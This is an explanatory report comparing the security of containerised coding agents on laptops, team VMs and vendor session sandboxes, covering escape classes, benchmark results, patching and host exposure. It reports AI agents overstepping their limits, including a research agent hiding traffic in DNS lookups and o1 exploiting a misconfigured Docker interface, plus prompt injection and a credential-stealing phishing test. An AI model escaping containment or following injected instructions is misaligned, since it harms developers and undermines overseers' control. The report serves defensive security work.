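# Running Containerised Coding Agents on a Laptop or on a Remote Host: How the Security Risks Compare

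## What is being compared, and what can go wrong?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a software task. Developers often limit the damage from a mistake or an attack by running the agent in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, network and other processes. The machine that runs the container, called the host, may be the developer's laptop or a remote machine provided by the developer's team or the agent's vendor. Changing the host changes what an attacker would find there and where the attacker could go next, even if the agent, the task and the container stay the same.

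### What a coding agent does on a machine

An agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. The agent's software sends a prompt to a language model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of fixing failing tests, where the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The agent can use any command that the developer could.

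Much of the code in this loop runs without anyone having read it. NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses) observes in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that coding tools "perform arbitrary code execution by design", because an agent has to run what it writes to see whether it works. Filtering the agent's commands helps only partly, because once a command starts another program, the agent's own software cannot see or control what that program does.

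A security analysis of coding agents has to start at a later stage of an attack than usual. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists initial access and execution before persistence and lateral movement (using one compromised machine or account to enter others). An ordinary intruder has to find a way to run code on the victim's machine, but the developer has already given a coding agent that ability. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agents' code on Linux, therefore assumes that an attacker may already have influenced the code in the sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a paper on a sandbox for Macs, goes further and treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of what made it hostile. Most sessions involve no hostile agent, but the assumption is sensible for judging a container,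 because a container matters most when other protections have failed.

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), separates the same two problems, what an attacker can persuade a model to decide and what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for the second problem, with Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor as targets. Its rules excluded manipulation of the model that crossed no security boundary, as well as exploits that needed an agent's unsafe modes. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products.

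### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Every program uses requests known as system calls to ask it for access to files, memory and devices. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, and tens of millions of lines of code handle them, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A bug anywhere in that code could give a program that can trigger it a way into the kernel.

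A container restricts what its processes can see by giving them their own process list, file system and network interfaces, but their system calls go to the same kernel as those from the rest of the machine. Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default and leaves about 300 open. A container escape happens when a process inside a container gains unauthorised access to the host's files or processes. It can exploit a bug in the kernel or in the software that starts containers, or a careless configuration.

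A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, separates it from the machine beneath. Code that takes over the kernel inside a VM still has to defeat the hypervisor or the program that simulates the VM's devices, and both are far smaller targets than a full kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts fast enough for a provider to create one per task. The microVM system Firecracker can start a VM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. gVisor is an option between containers and VMs. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so only about 70 kinds of call reach the real kernel. Anthropic warns against assuming that a VM is always safer than gVisor, because a VM's security depends on the quality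 of its hypervisor and simulated devices.

### The four setups

Four setups cover most of the ways in which developers run agents in isolation.

| Setup | Kernel beneath the agent | What an escape reaches first | How long the machine lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on a Linux laptop | The laptop's own | The laptop | Years |
| Container on a Mac or Windows laptop | That of a local Linux VM | The local VM, with the laptop behind it | Years |
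| Container on a team's remote VM | That of the remote VM | The remote VM and whatever else the team runs there | As long as the team keeps it |
| Vendor's session sandbox | Usually that of a VM created for the session | The session's own VM | One session |

In all four, the whole agent runs inside the isolated environment. This is less common than it may seem, because the main products' built-in sandboxes cover only part of the agent. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while its file-editing tools, hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) and connections to outside tools still run directly on the host. Bolin describes a similar limit in Codex. Many developers use no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 agent users used one, though the respondents came from Prasakis's own professional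 and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

The Mac and Windows setup needs an extra layer because a Linux container needs a Linux kernel. Docker Desktop supplies one by running all Linux containers inside a single customised VM. According to Docker's *Platform FAQs*, a container can open only those host files that the developer has shared with it and that the developer's account can open. The second condition gives little protection to the developer's own keys, which the account can open, so much depends on what the developer shares. Docker Desktop for Linux also uses a VM, so a Linux developer who installs it belongs with the Mac users. The Linux laptop setup here means containers that run directly on the laptop's kernel.

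On a team's remote VM, the hypervisor protects the cloud provider and its other customers from the agent, but it doesn't separate the agent's container from the team's other work on the same VM. The team is responsible for isolation, outgoing traffic and access to the code repository, as Anthropic points out for organisations that host agent sessions themselves. NVIDIA also warns that long-running environments accumulate cached credentials, code from earlier projects and generated scripts, and suggests destroying and rebuilding them on a schedule, for example weekly.

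A vendor's session sandbox avoids most of that accumulation. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session starts in a fresh VM with a new copy of the repository, and anything that exists only on the developer's laptop stays there. A credential proxy outside the sandbox adds the developer's real GitHub token to the agent's requests, so the token never enters the VM. Anthropic reclaims the VM after a period of inactivity, according to its *Claude Code on the web*. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a comparable product, which serves one user at a time and cannot reach that user's own machine. Developers can undo part of this protection by pasting a key into an Anthropic session's environment variables, which any command in the session can read. A team can also run a vendor's agent on its own machines, an option described in GitHub's *About customizing Copilot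 cloud agent's development environment*, but the team then has to do much of the isolation work itself.

Where the commands run determines whether a setup counts as laptop or remote. A developer who steers a laptop session from a phone is still using a laptop setup.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. The outside attacks that matter most for coding agents are prompt injection and hostile packages.

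Users can do harm on purpose or through carelessness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that training the model to follow the user's intentions doesn't help here, because the instruction came from the user.

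A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups, the requests that turn domain names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover these lookups.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a project's README file. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a poisoned README into the model's context.

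Hostile packages are a more direct threat, since installing a package often runs its code. They can also manipulate the agent. NVIDIA found a vulnerability in Codex through which a malicious dependency could add text to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent follows. NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker in this scenario can already run code. The added instructions also let the attacker influence the software that the agent writes.

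Moving the agent to a remote machine does little to prevent any of these, and mostly affects what happens afterwards. The agent runs the same loop in either place and reads mostly the same material. For example, a repository's own hooks, tool settings and instructions are copied into an Anthropic cloud session with the rest of the repository. A person at a laptop must sometimes catch more than a person who has left a remote session to run. But Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that this advantage is small.

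### The path of an attack

An attack that begins inside the container can pass through five stages:

1. Hostile action in the container: the agent, or a program it has started, misuses the files, keys and connections already available there.
2. Access to the host: the attacker's code gets out of the container, or changes something that the host will later run.
3. Use of what the host holds, such as other projects, saved passwords and logged-in sessions.
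4. Movement to other machines and accounts.
5. Persistence: the attacker arranges to keep access after the session ends.

According to MITRE's catalogue entry *Escape to Host* (2021), an attacker who completes the second stage and gains access to the host can set up persistence, reach the other containers on the machine and move on through the network. A benchmark reviewed by Rashidi has shown that capable models can find and exploit known kinds of container weakness, so this stage is more than a theoretical possibility.

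Real attacks do not strictly follow this order. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks that start from a prompt into seven stages and put persistence before lateral movement. At least 21 of the 36 studies and incidents they examined involved four or more stages (their introduction gives the count as at least 15). They also acknowledge that attackers skip and merge stages.

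An agent can do harm without escaping its container, and stronger isolation from the host doesn't prevent this. The agent needs the network to install packages and a credential to open a pull request, and as *Tracekit Box* argues, it can also use these to do harm. For example, an agent with a valid key to a company's database can delete the data without touching the host. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that sandboxes in general can protect the host and still fail to prevent the misuse of remote services through legitimate credentials.

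Where the agent runs affects three variables along these routes, and the phishing exercise illustrates each one. Suppose the same prompt reaches an agent in a container on the employee's laptop.

The prompt contains an instruction for the agent to read a file of cloud credentials. Whether that file exists depends on the host contents, meaning the files, credentials, sessions and identities on the host. A vendor's fresh VM, for example, would not contain the employee's file. Host contents matter mainly at the third stage, after an escape, but they matter from the first stage if a developer shares a whole home directory with the container.

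Next, the agent has to send the credentials out. Reachability covers which machines and services the agent can contact, and which can contact it. It matters at the first stage, when data leaves, and at the fourth, when an attacker looks for other machines to enter. A laptop can have connections that its owner easily forgets. According to Docker, Docker Desktop passes its containers' traffic through a process that inherits the user's VPN settings, so a container may be able to reach a company's internal network whenever the user is connected to the VPN. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing limits on outgoing traffic and secrets in plain text among four recurring failures reported by the company's red team.

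Credential lifetime is how long a key or token keeps working after a service issues it, unless someone revokes it first. It matters at the fourth and fifth stages, because an attacker with a working key can return from any machine, even after the container is deleted. A token that expires in an hour leaves little time for that, while a key with no expiry date may work for years. The three variables depend on one another, since even a permanent key is useless to an attacker if the agent can neither use it nor send it anywhere.

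None of the three captures well the persistence of hostile changes in the project's own code. The agent's job is to change code, and Anthropic notes that any setup that lets it write to the project also lets it do damage there. If a developer merges a hostile change, it remains after the sandbox is destroyed and runs wherever people build or use the software.

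## How likely is an agent to get out of its container in each place?

A coding agent is unlikely to escape from a well-configured, fully patched container, whether on a laptop or a remote machine, although the strongest hacking models have begun to change this. An agent in a carelessly configured container will probably get out if it tries. Location matters less than configuration, but it affects how many barriers lie between the agent and something valuable, and who has to patch flaws in them. The evidence comes from controlled tests and security advisories rather than counts of real escapes, so it is better for comparing setups than for estimating the probability of escape from any one of them.

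### Three classes of escape

Misconfiguration is the simplest way out. Someone starts the container with more access than its work requires, for example in Docker's privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions, or with write access to a folder of the host's system settings. The agent can then get out without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Coding work makes this mistake more likely. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) points out that coding agents routinely need to build and run containers of their own, and that running Docker inside a Docker container requires elevated privileges that undermine the isolation. Some developers share the Docker socket with the container instead, which lets the agent start new containers on the host.

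Runtime flaws are bugs in the container runtime, the software that sets up a container. The runtime has high privileges on the host because it has to build the restricted environment before the contained program starts. An attacker who tricks the runtime during setup may get it to grant access that the container should not have. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three such flaws in runc, the runtime that Docker and several other container systems use. All three allowed a full escape by bypassing runc's limits on writing to special files that control the kernel.

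An attacker could exploit the runc flaws only if the container started with custom mounts, which attach particular files or folders to its file system. The attacker would therefore have to supply the image (the template from which a container starts) or the Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image). A coding agent that builds whatever it finds in a repository can easily end up using an attacker's image or Dockerfile. According to Sarai, two alternatives to runc appeared to have much the same flaws, and AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) lists five more in containerd, another widely used runtime.

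Kernel flaws can defeat even a carefully configured container, because all the containers on a machine share a kernel. In July 2026 Red Hat tested a flaw called Copy Fail, which had been in Linux kernels since 2017. It lets an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program is only allowed to read. Red Hat ran an exploit for it in a standard container, with an additional tool restricting the agent's file access, system calls and network traffic. A second container, started afterwards from the same image, read the altered file. Red Hat labels the result "host compromised", which slightly overstates it, because the test showed one container corrupting another's files through the shared kernel. This is still serious, since an attacker could alter a program that the other container is about to run.

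### Barriers in each setup

A barrier here is a layer of software that an attacker has to defeat, or find misconfigured, to get further. The useful measure is the number of barriers between the agent and anything that the developer, the team or the vendor would mind losing.

| Setup | Barriers | What lies behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Container on a Linux laptop | One: the container | The laptop |
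| The same, with gVisor | Two: gVisor's own kernel, then the laptop's | The laptop |
| Container on a Mac or Windows laptop | Two: the container, then the local VM | The laptop |
| Laptop with a microVM for each session | One or two: the microVM, plus a container if the agent runs in one inside it | The laptop |
| Container on a team's remote VM | One: the container | The team's other work on that VM |
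| Vendor's session sandbox | One or two: the session's VM, plus a container if the vendor uses one inside it | The vendor's or cloud provider's machines |

By this count, a container on a team's remote VM is no harder to escape than one on a Linux laptop, because an agent that escapes can reach the team's files and services without getting past the cloud hypervisor. A Mac or Windows laptop has one more barrier than the remote VM.

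Barriers differ in strength, though, and the local VM on a Mac or Windows laptop is weaker than it looks. Docker Desktop's VM exists as much for convenience as for isolation, and it can share files with the laptop. In August 2025 Docker fixed a flaw that let a malicious container reach Docker's control program without the socket, start more containers and possibly open the user's files on the laptop. The attack used the VM's ordinary connections to the laptop, so it did not require breaking the hypervisor. Docker's stricter optional setting, Enhanced Container Isolation, did not prevent it.

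The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against relying on a container alone. Its guidance is that standard containers generally don't provide a strong security boundary, as summarised in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the VM to remove privileges and network access that the program doesn't need. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate its customers.

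A container that runs directly on a Linux laptop's kernel fails the NCSC's test. The other three basic setups meet the test as worded, but a team's remote VM serves the purpose of the advice only if the agent shares that VM with nothing else.

### What gVisor and microVMs add, and what they cost

gVisor and microVMs both address the weakness that Copy Fail exposed, because each puts another kernel between the agent's code and the host's. Red Hat ran its exploit in a microVM as well, and there it failed completely. Part of the reason was the way the microVM received its files, which gave the exploit nothing of the host's to write to. Red Hat sells the microVM product in question, but it also published a result that favours it less: the microVM did nothing to stop a simulated prompt injection from sending the agent's secrets to an outside server.

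Neither technology helps if a configuration mistake exposes the host. Edera, which sells VM-isolated containers, reports in its *Container Escape Benchmark* that its product blocked 16 of 18 known escapes outright. One of the other two involved a misconfigured shared folder. The same mistake would create a way out of a microVM on a laptop, where an agent usually gets its project through a folder shared with the host.

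How much gVisor slows an agent down depends on what the agent is doing. Anthropic estimates that pure computation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Coding agents do a lot of this file work, because installing packages and building projects can involve thousands of small files. A developer whose two-minute build now takes half an hour is likely to turn gVisor off.

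MicroVMs have different drawbacks, mainly start-up time and memory use. Firecracker starts quickly, but it runs only on Linux, so for a long time it was little use to most laptop owners. Docker therefore wrote its own software for running microVMs on Mac, Windows and Linux. In April 2026 it launched Docker Sandboxes, which gives each agent session a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker. The agent can then build containers without special privileges on the laptop. Docker gives no start-up measurements and warns against applying Firecracker's figures to Sandboxes, but it describes the product as light enough to start "in seconds", which is probably quick enough for an hour-long session.

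A laptop can have the same kind of barrier as a vendor's session sandbox, but it usually doesn't. Marchand and colleagues observe that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while local developer tools and open-source agents mostly use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. A vendor also chooses the barrier once for all its users, whereas each laptop owner has to choose separately.

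### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of a container when a weakness exists. Each of its 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. They assign four tasks to the orchestration layer (the software that manages containers across many machines), eight to the runtime and six to the kernel. Eight of the weaknesses are caused by misconfiguration, five by flaws in container software and five by flaws in the kernel.

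Each task runs a container inside a VM, and the model succeeds if it submits a secret string stored in a file on the VM, outside the container. A model that escapes is still inside the VM and has no access to the researchers' machines. The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. The difficulty ratings run from 1, for obvious misconfigurations that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, to 5, for flaws that would take one or two hours.

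In the original experiment, each model had five attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Many attempts cost about $1. The large models escaped easily at levels 1 and 2, which include privileged mode and the shared Docker socket. Level 3 has seven tasks, including two based on older runc flaws and three based on kernel flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at this level, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%. No model solved any task at level 4 or 5.

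Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku succeeded in 18% of attempts and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%, against 50% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. It stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, so its lower score probably reflects willingness as well as ability. When the researchers told two models which weakness was present, Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled, which suggests that it had often failed to find the weakness rather than to exploit it. GPT-5 gained little from the hint once it had enough tokens.

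These results were soon out of date. Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model ran a destructive exploit in it.

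Such crashes are a small argument for remote machines. Some, typically those that followed attacks on the kernel, took down the whole VM and not just the container. If that happens in a vendor's session sandbox, the developer loses a session, but on a Linux laptop without a VM, the same failed attempt could freeze the whole laptop.

The paper gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 0.49 in the original results and 56% in the comparison with Mythos Preview, and does not explain the difference. The 0.49 is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The 56% would fit solving ten of the 18 tasks at least once, the measure the paper uses for Mythos Preview in the same passage, although the text describes it as a share of samples. The 0.49 is safer to compare with the other original results.

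### From planted flaws to real containers

None of these numbers is the chance that an agent will escape from a container in ordinary use. That chance is roughly a product of three others:

chance of escape ≈ chance that a usable weakness exists × chance that the agent tries to get out × chance that the attempt works

SandboxEscapeBench sets the first two to one and measures the third. The planted flaws that have public identifiers date from 2016 to 2024, and a developer who keeps their machine updated will have none of them. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI's summary of the original tests, reports that every successful breakout used an already disclosed vulnerability. Patches and correct settings would therefore have blocked them.

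However, the first two factors are well above zero for many developers. Marchand and colleagues accidentally left four ways out while building the benchmark, and models found them. Two of these required no container flaw, because the model logged in to the surrounding VM over the network with default login details. If people designing a security test make such mistakes, developers setting up a container in a hurry will make them too. As for whether an agent tries, the researchers recall a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model was solving a hacking exercise, but a bug in the test infrastructure had taken down the container it was supposed to attack. The intended route was therefore impossible. The model came across a misconfigured Docker control interface on the machine running the test and used it to start containers and read protected files.

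Tests by the security firm Escape cover a case that SandboxEscapeBench leaves out, a container with no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by one of the firm's researchers, describes eleven containers, of which nine had a misconfiguration and two were hardened controls, one using runc and the other adding gVisor. Four Claude models (Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku) had a command line inside each container, a budget of $2 per attempt and instructions to read a file on the host. They were told that this meant escaping the container, but not how to do it.

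The three larger models escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth and subtlest. Haiku escaped from five, each on the first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either hardened container in any test. The models and the prompt were the same for both kinds of container, so this is the best available evidence that careful configuration matters more than the choice of machine.

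The evidence that hardened containers hold is weaker than it may look. Most of the 63 runs were on misconfigured containers. Opus 5 went through the main set three times, and if the other models did so once each, the two hardened containers faced about a dozen attempts between them. Even with a true success rate of around 20%, twelve attempts could all fail. The stronger models also gave up early, after trying between seven and 22 things on a container they couldn't solve. Escape published the results in a sponsored article, where a firm is unlikely to include anything unflattering, though it had no obvious reason to want the hardened containers to hold. The tests show that a hardened container stops a quick, cheap attempt, but they don't show how it would fare against a longer, more expensive one.

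### A patient attempt on a virtual machine

In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits gave a model much more time and a harder target. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how GPT 5.6-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, attacked an ordinary VM on the researcher's own Linux machine. The VM used QEMU and KVM, the standard Linux software for running VMs. Trail of Bits counts three escapes.

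The first attempt used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. After about an hour, the whole machine froze. This was strictly a crash, but the model had built a working approach, and Trail of Bits has no doubt that it would have succeeded with some revision. The researcher then installed the Linux distribution's latest kernel. Next, the model got out through the library that gives the VM its network connection, using a known flaw that the distribution had not fixed and another bug that nobody had labelled as a security problem. Finally, the researcher rebuilt the VM software from the newest source code. Over roughly twelve hours, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined three of them with a fourth, known flaw into a reliable escape. The newest kernel had a fix for the fourth flaw, but the distribution's kernel did not.

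Several details made the task easier than a real attack would be. The model was told to escape and had few limits on time or money. It started on the host and connected into the VM, which the researcher accepted because the final exploit could be checked for cheating. The researcher also rebooted the machine whenever it froze, which a real victim might not do. These details don't change the main result, that the model escaped from an up-to-date general-purpose VM in less than a day.

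The model did not escape from Firecracker, though it again crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. Trail of Bits thinks it might have escaped with more time, and attributes the better result to Firecracker exposing much less code. Even a harmless feature such as a virtual display gives an attacker more code to search for bugs.

The table of barriers counts a general-purpose VM on a laptop and a microVM at a cloud provider as one barrier each, but the microVM is clearly harder to break. Session sandboxes have the further advantage of lasting for only one session, whereas a long-lived VM on a laptop or a team's server gives an attacker weeks. An attack that needs twelve hours of trial and error is much less practical in a machine that lasts two hours. Trail of Bits recommends limiting an agent's time and starting each use from a clean environment.

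For most developers today, the likelier threat is an agent that a README file has misled into stealing whatever the container already holds, rather than a model with this level of skill. But models' abilities spread quickly. As a related sign, Escape's article mentions that Tencent used an AI system that hunts for kernel bugs to find a flaw that had been in Linux for about nine years. In one setup, the flaw could let a VM write into the program running it on the host.

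### Who installs the fixes, and how fast

Careful configuration closes the first class of escape, but only patching closes the other two, and patching differs in practice between a laptop and a remote host. The runc flaws of November 2025 offer a good comparison because laptops and remote fleets needed the same fix at the same time.

Sarai sent the details privately to vendors on 16 October 2025 and published them on 5 November, along with corrected versions of runc. Vendors used the 20 days in between to prepare fixes. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) is dated 4 November, and on 5 November both Docker and AWS had released fixes or were preparing them. A patch was therefore available almost everywhere at once, but who had to act on it differed.

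| Setup | Who installs the fix | What it took in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Container on a Linux laptop | The developer, or automatic updates | Updating the packages from Ubuntu or Docker |
| Container on a Mac or Windows laptop | The developer, through the desktop application | For AWS's tool Finch, updating the application and then recreating its VM |
| Container on a team's remote VM | The team | Updating the machine or replacing it with one built from a new image |
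| Vendor's session sandbox | The vendor | For the nearest AWS equivalent, Fargate on ECS, nothing: tasks started after 5 November had the fix |

The Finch case shows that a laptop can stay vulnerable after its owner updates the container application. Finch runs containers in a local VM, as Docker Desktop does, and the flawed copy of runc was inside that VM, so updating the application alone did not replace it. Docker Desktop updates can also be delayed, because Docker releases them gradually, and they typically reach users within a week. But a Docker Desktop update can also fix the local VM's kernel, as an entry in Releasebot's *Docker Desktop Updates & Release Notes* shows, so the user doesn't have to maintain a second Linux system by hand.

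Remote machines did not always get the fix sooner than laptops. AWS replaced some customers' machines automatically, but this could take up to 21 days from a machine's launch if the customer had set limits on disruption. Customers of one version of Fargate had to delete their running containers to get the fix. Some parts of SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, received it only from 25 November. A team that ran containers on plain cloud VMs was in much the same position as a laptop owner, but probably had more machines to update and more people who would object to a restart.

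People who delay updates sometimes have good reason to. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025), published on 24 November, corrects a fault that the first runc update had introduced. Sarai had also warned vendors of several side effects. A team that waited three weeks would have avoided the fault but stayed exposed to three public escape routes. Session sandboxes mostly avoid this dilemma, because a vendor can try the new version on some of its sessions and withdraw it without having to repair any long-lived machine.

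Who has to fix a hypervisor flaw depends on where the VM runs. Januscape, the kernel flaw behind the first Trail of Bits escape, became public on 6 July 2026. The fix has to go into the kernel that runs the VMs (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). The provider has to install it for a cloud VM, and the team can do nothing about it, while the owner of a Linux laptop has to install it for VMs running there. Five days after the disclosure, the fix was still pending for every Ubuntu release. In the meantime, owners could protect themselves by switching off nested virtualisation, the ability to run one VM inside another, because the flaw affects only machines that allow it.

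That workaround is awkward for teams that want to follow the NCSC's advice without renting a machine for each agent. They could run microVMs inside an ordinary cloud VM, but this normally requires nested virtualisation, so the extra barrier between the agent and the team's other work would depend on the feature that Januscape exploited.

A laptop owner who installs every update may still lack the latest fixes. The Trail of Bits machine ran Debian 12, an older release that many people choose for its stability and that still receives security updates. After the researcher had installed every available update, the model escaped through a library flaw that Debian had not yet fixed. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement for this kind of work.

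Some settings also protect a machine before anyone knows about the flaw. According to Sarai, attacks using two of the three runc flaws would have failed against a container whose programs ran without administrator rights, or one whose administrator had no such rights on the host. Running the runtime with reduced privileges would have blocked most of the third. These settings are available on both a laptop and a team's VM, and they barely slow the container. But Docker does not by default stop a container's administrator from having administrator rights on the host, so on either machine someone has to know about that setting and configure it.

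## How can an agent affect the laptop without breaking its container?

An agent in an intact container can affect the laptop mainly by writing files that programs on the laptop later run, or by using connections through which those programs act on its behalf. Developers open most of these routes themselves, because a container with no link to the laptop would be little use for everyday work. Moving the agent to a remote machine closes the routes that work automatically, but not those the developer reopens, for example by pulling the agent's branch and running it on the laptop.

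### What each connection hands over

A shared folder is the most common connection. The developer makes the project's folder available inside the container, so the agent and the developer's editor work on the same files. The agent can create, change or delete anything in the folder, and the changes appear on the laptop at once.

The authority this gives the agent depends on the folder. Anthropic advises administrators of its desktop app to list the folders that people work in and not the home folder, which holds SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and shell startup files. The laptop runs the startup files whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can change them can run commands on the laptop. Sharing the home folder as read-only prevents such changes, but the agent can still read the keys. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, also has a mode that allows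 writing but not deleting. This helps more against accidents than against attacks, since an attacker usually wants to add something.

An agent can also use a shared folder to affect files outside it. It can leave a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, in this case elsewhere on the laptop. A program on the laptop that follows the link will read or write there with the user's own rights. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* records a flaw of this kind in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, where a sandboxed command could create the link and the unsandboxed part of Claude Code would later write through it. Anthropic notes that software has to work out where a link leads before deciding whether the path is allowed.

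The Docker socket gives an agent much more access. Programs use this local connection to send commands to Docker's background service, which on Linux normally runs with administrator rights. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the service will share any folder on the host with a new container on request. An agent that can use the socket can therefore give itself access to the whole machine without exploiting a bug. In July 2026, AI-Jail, a tool for sandboxing agents, stopped providing Docker access by default. Users now have to turn it on, and they see a warning when they do.

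In *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers*, Demmel describes a compromise for developers whose agents need some access to Docker. A filter in front of the Docker socket lets the agent list other containers and read their logs, which is useful for debugging, but rejects requests to start containers or run commands in them. If the agent needs something more, such as a database backup, a small separate service does that one job on request. The filter limits what the agent can do to other containers better than what it can learn about them, because the agent can still inspect their settings, which may include passwords.

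An SSH agent is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds a developer's SSH keys and uses them to answer login requests. Forwarding it into a container lets programs there log in to GitHub or to a server as the developer, while the keys stay on the laptop. Linux Audit's *SSH ForwardAgent option* warns that anyone who can reach the forwarded connection can use every identity loaded in the SSH agent, even if they can't read the keys. An attacker can't copy the keys this way, and can use them only while the connection is open.

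Editor integrations are easy to overlook because the editor sets them up automatically. The dev containers feature in Microsoft's editor VS Code runs the editor's working parts inside a container and leaves its window on the laptop. The editor opens several connections between the laptop and the container. According to Demmel, these can let the container use the developer's SSH agent and Git credentials, and some can run commands on the laptop. The agent may therefore be able to use the developer's keys even if the developer was careful not to share them.

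Demmel could not close these connections just by clearing them in the container's configuration, because the editor restored some whenever it started a new process and created others more than a minute after start-up. Demmel now uses three overlapping measures, one of which repeatedly deletes the connections for the first five minutes, and accepts a small remaining risk during that time. The agent can still commit changes locally but cannot push them anywhere, so Demmel can review them first. Few developers are likely to do this much work, and a later version of the editor could stop these measures from working.

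### Files that the laptop later trusts

In July 2026 Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI agents, published seven ways around the restrictions on coding agents in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox itself.

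This works because, besides source code, a project folder may hold editor tasks, hooks and a copy of the Python interpreter, which the developer's tools look for automatically. For example, an editor's Python extension may run an interpreter it finds in the project just to identify it, and a Git extension may scan the repository as soon as the folder opens. The tools' designers assumed that the developer or a colleague had written these files. If an agent can write them too, confining its writing to the project folder no longer stops it from running code elsewhere.

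Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes. They tested the products' built-in sandboxes and approval rules, which restrict a program running directly on the laptop. The last column of the table is therefore an inference about containers.

| Failure mode | Findings | Does it carry over to a container? |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox policy that allows everything except listed operations | One, in Antigravity | Mostly no: the policy is specific to process sandboxes on a Mac |
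| Project files that the laptop treats as instructions | Four: three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | Yes, if the container shares the project folder |
| A command approved by name, whatever its arguments | One, in Codex | Partly: the command runs in the container but can change shared files |
| A privileged background service within the agent's reach | One, in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Yes, if the developer shares the service's socket |

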